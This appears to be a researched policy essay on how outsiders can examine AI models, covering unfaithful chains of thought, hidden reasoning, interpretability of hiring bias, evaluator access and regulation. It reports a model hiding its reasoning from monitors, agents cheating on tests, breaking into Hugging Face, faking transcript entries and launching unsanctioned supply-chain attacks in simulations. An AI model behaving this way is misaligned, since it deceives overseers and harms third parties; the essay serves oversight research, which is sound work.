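In the largest of these experiments, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science and added hints, such as a remark that suggested an answer. Over 41,832 runs, Young counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Earlier tests by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

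These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Differences between studies may therefore partly reflect how each one counted.

Using a simple keyword count, Young also found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer gets much less evidence than one who can read the reasoning.

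Other evidence is more encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both measures when working on difficult problems.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. A model that has to write out its working to solve a hard problem will probably include the important steps. Screening a CV requires much less reasoning, and Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model can easily write a plausible justification afterwards, since nearly every CV lacks something. A model's explanation of its decision about an applicant therefore deserves little trust.

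The firm can still test the explanation by adding cloud experience to her CV and sending it again. If the answer is still "no", the explanation was at best incomplete. If the answer is "yes", cloud experience did matter, though something the explanation left out may have mattered as well. The firm shouldn't ask the model to predict the outcome instead. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can't reliably identify the smallest change that would reverse their own decisions.

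### Reasoning that customers can't read

Several providers show customers only a summary of the model's chain of thought, or none of it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said its reasons for hiding the raw text included user experience, competition and its own ability to monitor the model. The concern about monitoring is that a developer that displayed the raw text would want it to be presentable, and training the model to write presentable reasoning could teach it to leave out what the developer needs to see. Anthropic also has a commercial reason, because Claude's reasoning is what distillers, who train other models on its outputs, want most.

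These are respectable reasons, but customers still end up with less evidence about decisions they are responsible for. Summarizing adds another step where the real reason can be lost, and customers can't compare the summary with the original.

Outside evaluators run into the same limits. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing, but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. The UK's AISI had trouble even with the summaries, because up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

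OpenAI can read its models' full chains of thought, but has found them less useful than before. It measures *monitorability*, or how well a second model can work out what the first one did. For most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, sometimes almost empty ones. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap disappeared, but not all of it. In a test based on patients' opinions about health questions, the testers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers in this test cited the change more often than Sol's did.

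Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of medium length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked who had been called the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model not to think about the question. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so the reasoning text didn't show how it found the answer.

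OpenAI's shorter safety overview says that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The most alarming findings do, but the system card also reports lower monitorability where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause this change by directly grading the model's reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause. It says that Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text. That offers little reassurance about simpler tasks such as CV screening, where the model may not need to write any reasoning. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said on X that he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

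### Was it the model that said no?

The firm can't always be sure that the model made the decision. Suppose another applicant managed computers for a virology laboratory and describes its research in detail on her CV. If the firm uses Claude Fable 5, the biology classifier might flag the CV. A carelessly written program that treats every response except "yes" as a "no" would then reject her, although no model had evaluated her application. If the firm has turned on fallback, a weaker model would evaluate her application while Fable 5 evaluated everyone else's.

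A refusal can come from the model's training, a filter, or instructions that the user can't see. Some providers label the cause, as Anthropic does for its classifiers, but a label can be missing, and an app may not pass it on. A user without a label can remove suspicious words and try again. If the request then succeeds, those words mattered, but the user may still not know whether the model or the filter caused the refusal. OpenAI also makes Astra more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk, so two firms could send an identical request through identical filters and get different results without knowing why.

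Hidden instructions affect ordinary answers too. The firm, or the company that sold it the screening software, writes a system prompt that applicants never see. That prompt might include a requirement missing from the job advertisement. If so, the model may have followed its instructions perfectly, and the employer's requirement would explain the decision.

Even the person who writes an instruction may not know how it affects a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks found that a description of Meta's company culture produced a racial bias of 6 to 9 percentage points in hiring decisions by three leading commercial models when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking the models to reason first removed the bias, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants brought it back. An employer who only wanted to be more selective could therefore have introduced racial bias without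 knowing it. If the provider has changed the service since the decision, testing the same instructions today may not reproduce the original result.

### What the weights would and wouldn't show

Much of this opacity exists because the provider withholds information. It could show the model's full reasoning, say which filter acted and disclose the instructions it gives the model, although each disclosure would have drawbacks.

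The other kind of difficulty would remain even if the firm had the whole model on its own computers. None of the model's billions of weights is labelled "reject people without cloud experience", so the firm could watch every step of the calculation and still not know what most of it meant. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what these calculations mean, and hiring has become one of its test cases.

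Karvonen and Marks used a fairly simple method. They recorded a model's activations on invented scenarios about people of one group, did the same for another group, and averaged each set. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *u*, along which the activations shift when the person's race or sex changes. The researchers also calculated the midpoint between the groups, *b*. While the model read a CV, they changed its activations, *v*, to

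v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here *v · u* measures how far the activations lean towards one group. The formula sets this value to the midpoint for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer and to every token.

In four open-weight models, the edit cut the bias to under 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to under one. Before the edit, the bias had reached 11 points in one of the models, Mistral Small 24B. The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names that suggested race and the only clue was membership of a university's alumni group. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

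Altering the model's internal representation of race or sex removes most of the bias, which shows that the bias depends largely on that representation. The firm could not learn this by changing names. Karvonen and Marks could measure the same bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini through their APIs, but they could edit only the models whose weights they had.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to expertise, and pushing the activations along it noticeably changed which candidates a model accepted. But the hiring decisions of Google's Gemma models tracked their own measure of expertise, while Meta's Llama models relied on other attributes. A Gemma model and a Llama model could therefore reject the same applicant for different reasons, and a customer who saw only their answers could not tell that the reasons differed.

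*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) traces biases to alignment, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to behave. The models it examined favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Alignment had shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower chances of getting the job, and their representations of race and gender in the opposite direction. This internal evidence gives a developer a place to start looking for a remedy, which a list of biased answers would not. It also makes the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of a few CVs.

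These methods all begin with a concept the researcher has chosen, such as race or expertise. If the applicant lost her interview because of something nobody has thought to look for, the methods won't reveal it. A direction calculated from averages may also capture other differences between the groups. Karvonen and Marks had to refine their edit because a cruder version left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, which suggests that it had removed more than race and sex. Casper and colleagues, who argue for white-box access, acknowledge that researchers have fully explained how networks work only for simple tasks.

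With an open-weight model, the firm could neutralise race and sex and rerun her application. A change from "no" to "yes" would be good evidence that one of them had contributed, especially if it happened every time. If the answer stayed "no", the firm could tell her that race and sex were probably not decisive. It still couldn't tell her whether the reason was her lack of cloud experience, the gap in her CV or a combination of details that no recruiter would recognise as a reason.

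## How could outsiders examine a model more deeply without receiving its weights?

A provider can keep the weights on its own servers and still let outsiders run tests that an ordinary API doesn't allow. It can offer researchers a richer API, run their test programs for them, let them work in a secure room on its premises, or embed them among its staff.

| Arrangement | What becomes testable | What could leak | Who has to trust whom |
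|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | How close a decision was; what further training brings out | Answers and probabilities that help someone copy the model; a version without its refusals | The provider trusts the researcher's purpose, and the researcher trusts that the API serves the model it names |
| Tests the provider runs | What happens when someone alters the model's internal activity | A little information in each result | The researcher trusts the provider to run the right test on the right model |
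| Secure room | The internals themselves, with new tests as surprises come up | Whatever visitors remember or write down | The provider trusts the visitors, and they trust that they have been given the real model and complete records |
| Embedded evaluators | Also how staff trained the model and responded to warnings | Plans, methods and unreleased models | The provider trusts the evaluators, and the public trusts them to stay independent |

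### What researchers asked for

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) investigates how much model access safety research needs. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers published since 2020, recorded how each team accessed the model it studied, and interviewed 12 researchers.

In 32 of the papers, the researchers or their organisation had built the model. Another 22 papers studied open-source models, six used an API, and six combined several kinds of access. Only one of the 18 academic papers relied on internal access. Five of the six API papers were evaluations, which mostly require only questions and answers. None of the 25 papers on interpretability relied on an API alone.

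The sample probably overstates the share of insiders, because the search began with papers from five AI companies and research groups and then added papers that cited them. It also can't include research that nobody was able to do. The interviews fill some of that gap. Seven interviewees, all academics, said they often chose projects based on what access they had. One of them couldn't study how models respond to further training because there was no practical way to train them.

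Eight complained that providers disclosed too little about their models. In one published paper, the author explained a model's behaviour by assuming that the developer had trained it on human feedback. Several credible sources later told the author that the assumption was wrong, so the explanation no longer applied.

Bucknall and Trager propose a *research API* with five features that ordinary APIs lack or offer only in part:

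- information about which model is answering, its size, its training data and any later training
- the probabilities behind each answer, and control over how the model picks its words
- old versions that stay available after newer ones come out
- the ability to train the model further, with details of how the provider does it
- "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of later training

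The probabilities alone would help the firm that screens job applicants. Without them, it has to estimate the chance of a "no" by sending the same application again and again. The number of requests it needs is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where *p* is the true chance and *m* is the margin of error. For a borderline applicant and a margin of one percentage point, that comes to about 9,600 requests. With the probabilities, one request is enough. A model family would let a researcher compare the same model before and after its developer taught it how to behave, and see whether a hiring bias appeared at that stage.

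People can also misuse these features. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and a rival can learn more from probabilities than from plain answers. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) describes a 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that steal parts of a commercial language model. A research API loosens the controls on modification and reproduction that Shevlane thought essential, so Bucknall and Trager would reserve it for sufficiently trusted researchers with relevant projects.

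Parts of their proposal exist. OpenAI offers dated versions, and by 2023 it had a programme that subsidised researchers' use of its API. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's public models. Both had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. But that was a private arrangement between the two companies, and no leading provider seems to offer the full list as a standing service that a university laboratory could apply to use.

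### Sending the test to the model

Outsiders can run some tests on a model's internals without seeing those internals. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe on a model's activations without reading them. The researcher can also switch off part of a model and measure the effect without knowing the values that part held.

A researcher could send a program to the provider and get back only the results. Karvonen and Marks edited the internals of open-weight models to neutralise race and sex, but could only measure the bias of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini from outside. With this arrangement, they could send their editing program and a set of CVs to Anthropic, which would run Claude on the CVs with and without the edit and return the interview rates for each.

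Limiting the size of each result would make the weights hard to copy. At 10 kilobytes per result, copying a one-terabyte file of weights would take 100 million results. A design secret can be much smaller than the weights, so the provider would still have to read an outsider's program before running it.

The researcher has to trust that the provider ran the program on the model it sells. They would catch a crude substitution of another model by including some CVs whose answers they had already collected through the public API. The process can also be slow, because an odd result often raises a new question, which requires another program and another wait.

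Visitors to a secure room work on the provider's machines, cannot copy the weights, and leave with notes that the provider has checked. They can follow up an odd result at once. This arrangement would suit most of the white-box tests that Casper and colleagues want auditors to run. The on-site work that evaluators did or arranged with OpenAI in 2026 is close to it, although much of that work concerned records of what models had done, and only one of the evaluators mainly studied model internals.

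### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

The UK's AISI has unusual black-box access. As a trusted testing partner, it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers to find out what a model can do without them.

AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's classifiers off before the model's release. It reported on 28 September that Astra carried out "unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations" more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, so one break-in can reach everyone who installs it. The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets lay outside the task. The targets included simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

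An ordinary customer would probably not have discovered this. The public got access to Astra only after AISI's tests, and with filters that block most work on exploits. A customer whose task was interrupted would have learned that a safeguard had stopped it, but not that the model had been about to attack a stranger.

Socket also describes a different simulation that ranked the two models in the opposite order. It recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's test gave outsiders a reason to doubt the conclusion they would have drawn from that result alone, that the newer model was better behaved.

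AISI's figure doesn't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, where the filters are on and the tasks are different. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure such results hold outside the settings tested. In its long simulated cyberattacks, AISI also lacked many summaries of Astra's reasoning, so it could record what the model did more easily than it could learn why.

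This access depends on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Hugging Face could investigate the July break-in from its own servers, but the explanation for the attack was in OpenAI's records. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining those records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

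Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for a way to cheat and within hours worked out how to generate the secret code that proved success. But they thought the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the code improperly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were worried about.

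So a false belief, visible only in the agents' reasoning, apparently led to the break-in. A customer sending questions to Astra or any other OpenAI model through an API could not have discovered this, or that roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes were small, but investigators and monitoring systems rely on these records.

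METR also traced who was giving orders and found that one agent coordinated much of the work. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that originated with it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, once to answer questions about the data and once to supply a more complete set of transcripts. Until the last visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent. A report written after the first two days would probably have contained that mistake.

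Several things stayed closed:

- OpenAI set the questions and the dates. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, and so were a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.
- It could remove non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others.
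- There was too much text for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of the API. It admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider this risk.

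The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. For the worst incidents, METR now wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### What became of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators at the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator could watch a model being trained and ask staff about their decisions, neither of which is possible through an API.

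Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty's ties to Anthropic make it a poor choice for convincing sceptics, even if its work is careful. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

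OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
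| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with raw chains of thought |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task. That is far more than any customer gets, but less than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI described METR's assignment as narrower than METR had proposed.

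Access to staff is the hardest kind for outsiders to get. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet.

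Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

An assessor working inside a company will also learn less if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had publicly raised concerns about how hard Astra's reasoning was to monitor. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't settle who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid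 to speak.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about any such model. Its published results will therefore cover only released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily and thinks it chose credible partners, but he concludes that it hasn't kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it's a pity, because the one assessor whose main job is to study the inside of the models does so chiefly for the company that built them.

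### Security, secrets and cost

Providers have good reason to worry about security. OpenAI has described how Irregular, an outside testing firm, mistakenly connected a simulated hacking exercise to the internet. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring found data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI says its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and it published an update on its security changes in October.

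But developers' own tests have gone wrong in the same way, and on a much larger scale in the Hugging Face case. The incidents are a better argument for improving test environments everywhere than for keeping tests in-house. Evaluators who work on the provider's machines also don't create another copy of the model that could be stolen.

The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another company at the same time. The bar on working elsewhere seems fair, but having employees watch would make it even harder for staff to speak freely.

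The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes, readers need to know about the method, but competitors would want to know about it too. Both companies had promised in September that evaluators would control their own publications. According to two people who spoke to Reuters, the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position appeared to soften within days.

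Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not claim the right to approve the whole text. Under Apollo's terms, which are a sensible compromise, OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be cut, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, so readers can tell that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

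*Cost* comes partly from computing. METR's $400,000 in credits paid for six days of on-site work and related experiments, and one doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that even ordinary API tests get expensive when the results have to be statistically significant. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving each project the least access it needs, so a team that only needs probabilities shouldn't have to use a secure room.

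Someone also has to pay the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs "a viable business model". An evaluator paid by the company whose model it examines has a reason to please that company. Evaluators that refuse the company's money, as METR and Transluce do, avoid this problem, but they need other funders and still depend on the company for access.

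### What the law can compel

The European Union has the strongest power to inspect models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the large language models sold through APIs. It can demand documents from a provider. If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at the EU level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

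This lets the Commission examine a model without the provider's invitation, which METR could not do. But the provider only has to give access to the Commission and its experts, so customers and independent researchers gain no access. The Commission also has to protect any trade secrets it learns.

The AI Act's *right to an explanation* might give the rejected job applicant more. It applies when someone uses a high-risk AI system, such as a recruitment tool, to help make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. However, she probably can't rely on the right before 2 December 2027, because an amending law has postponed the rules for this kind of high-risk system until then.

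Even then, she would have to ask the employer, because the duty falls on whoever used the system to make the decision. The employer could usefully tell her that a model recommended rejection, what instructions the model had, and how much weight a recruiter gave the recommendation. But the employer doesn't know why the model made that recommendation, and this right doesn't oblige the model's provider to show her anything.

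The US state of Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. An audit gives the auditor access to a company's records, so customers and researchers will benefit only from what the auditor or the company makes public. The White House Accord also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and, as Reuters notes, doesn't specify how they should conduct their reviews.

Outsiders may learn more through a lawsuit, since a court can order a company to hand over relevant documents. California has sued OpenAI and claims that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

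### Researchers without an invitation

Most independent researchers will never work inside an AI company, so they use the same accounts as everyone else, under the same rules. To find out whether a filter can be broken, a researcher has to try to break it, and the provider's systems record a user sending one forbidden request after another. The provider may ban the account, which ends the study, or claim that the researcher has broken its terms. Researchers who fear either response may choose a safer subject or withhold their results.

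Software security has largely solved the same problem. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report flaws responsibly, and some pay them. Freedom to Tinker reports broad agreement among speakers at the 2024 workshop that AI evaluators need similar protection, which scholars call a *safe harbour*. The legal part is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and the technical part protects researchers' accounts from being suspended for it.

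Attackers could pose as researchers to get this protection. A provider could reduce this risk by asking people to register a project before starting and to report any serious flaw privately before publishing it. It could also leave its filters on for registered researchers, because the protection covers their accounts and doesn't entitle them to dangerous answers. Anyone who published a working jailbreak without warning, or sold one, would lose the protection. Some impostors would still get in, but they would gain little beyond some extra attempts under a registered name.

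A safe harbour lets outsiders test a model more freely, but they still depend on what companies choose to publish to learn how it was built. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project led from Stanford University, scores these disclosures. The average score in its latest edition, from December 2025, was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition, though some of the questions had changed.

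The index gives credit for disclosure even when it doesn't provide enough information to check a claim. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, a company earns the point for web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, if it names its crawler and explains how website owners can block it. OpenAI does both for GPTBot. But to find out whether a model learned a worrying answer from a particular website, a researcher would need the training data itself, or at least a way to search it.
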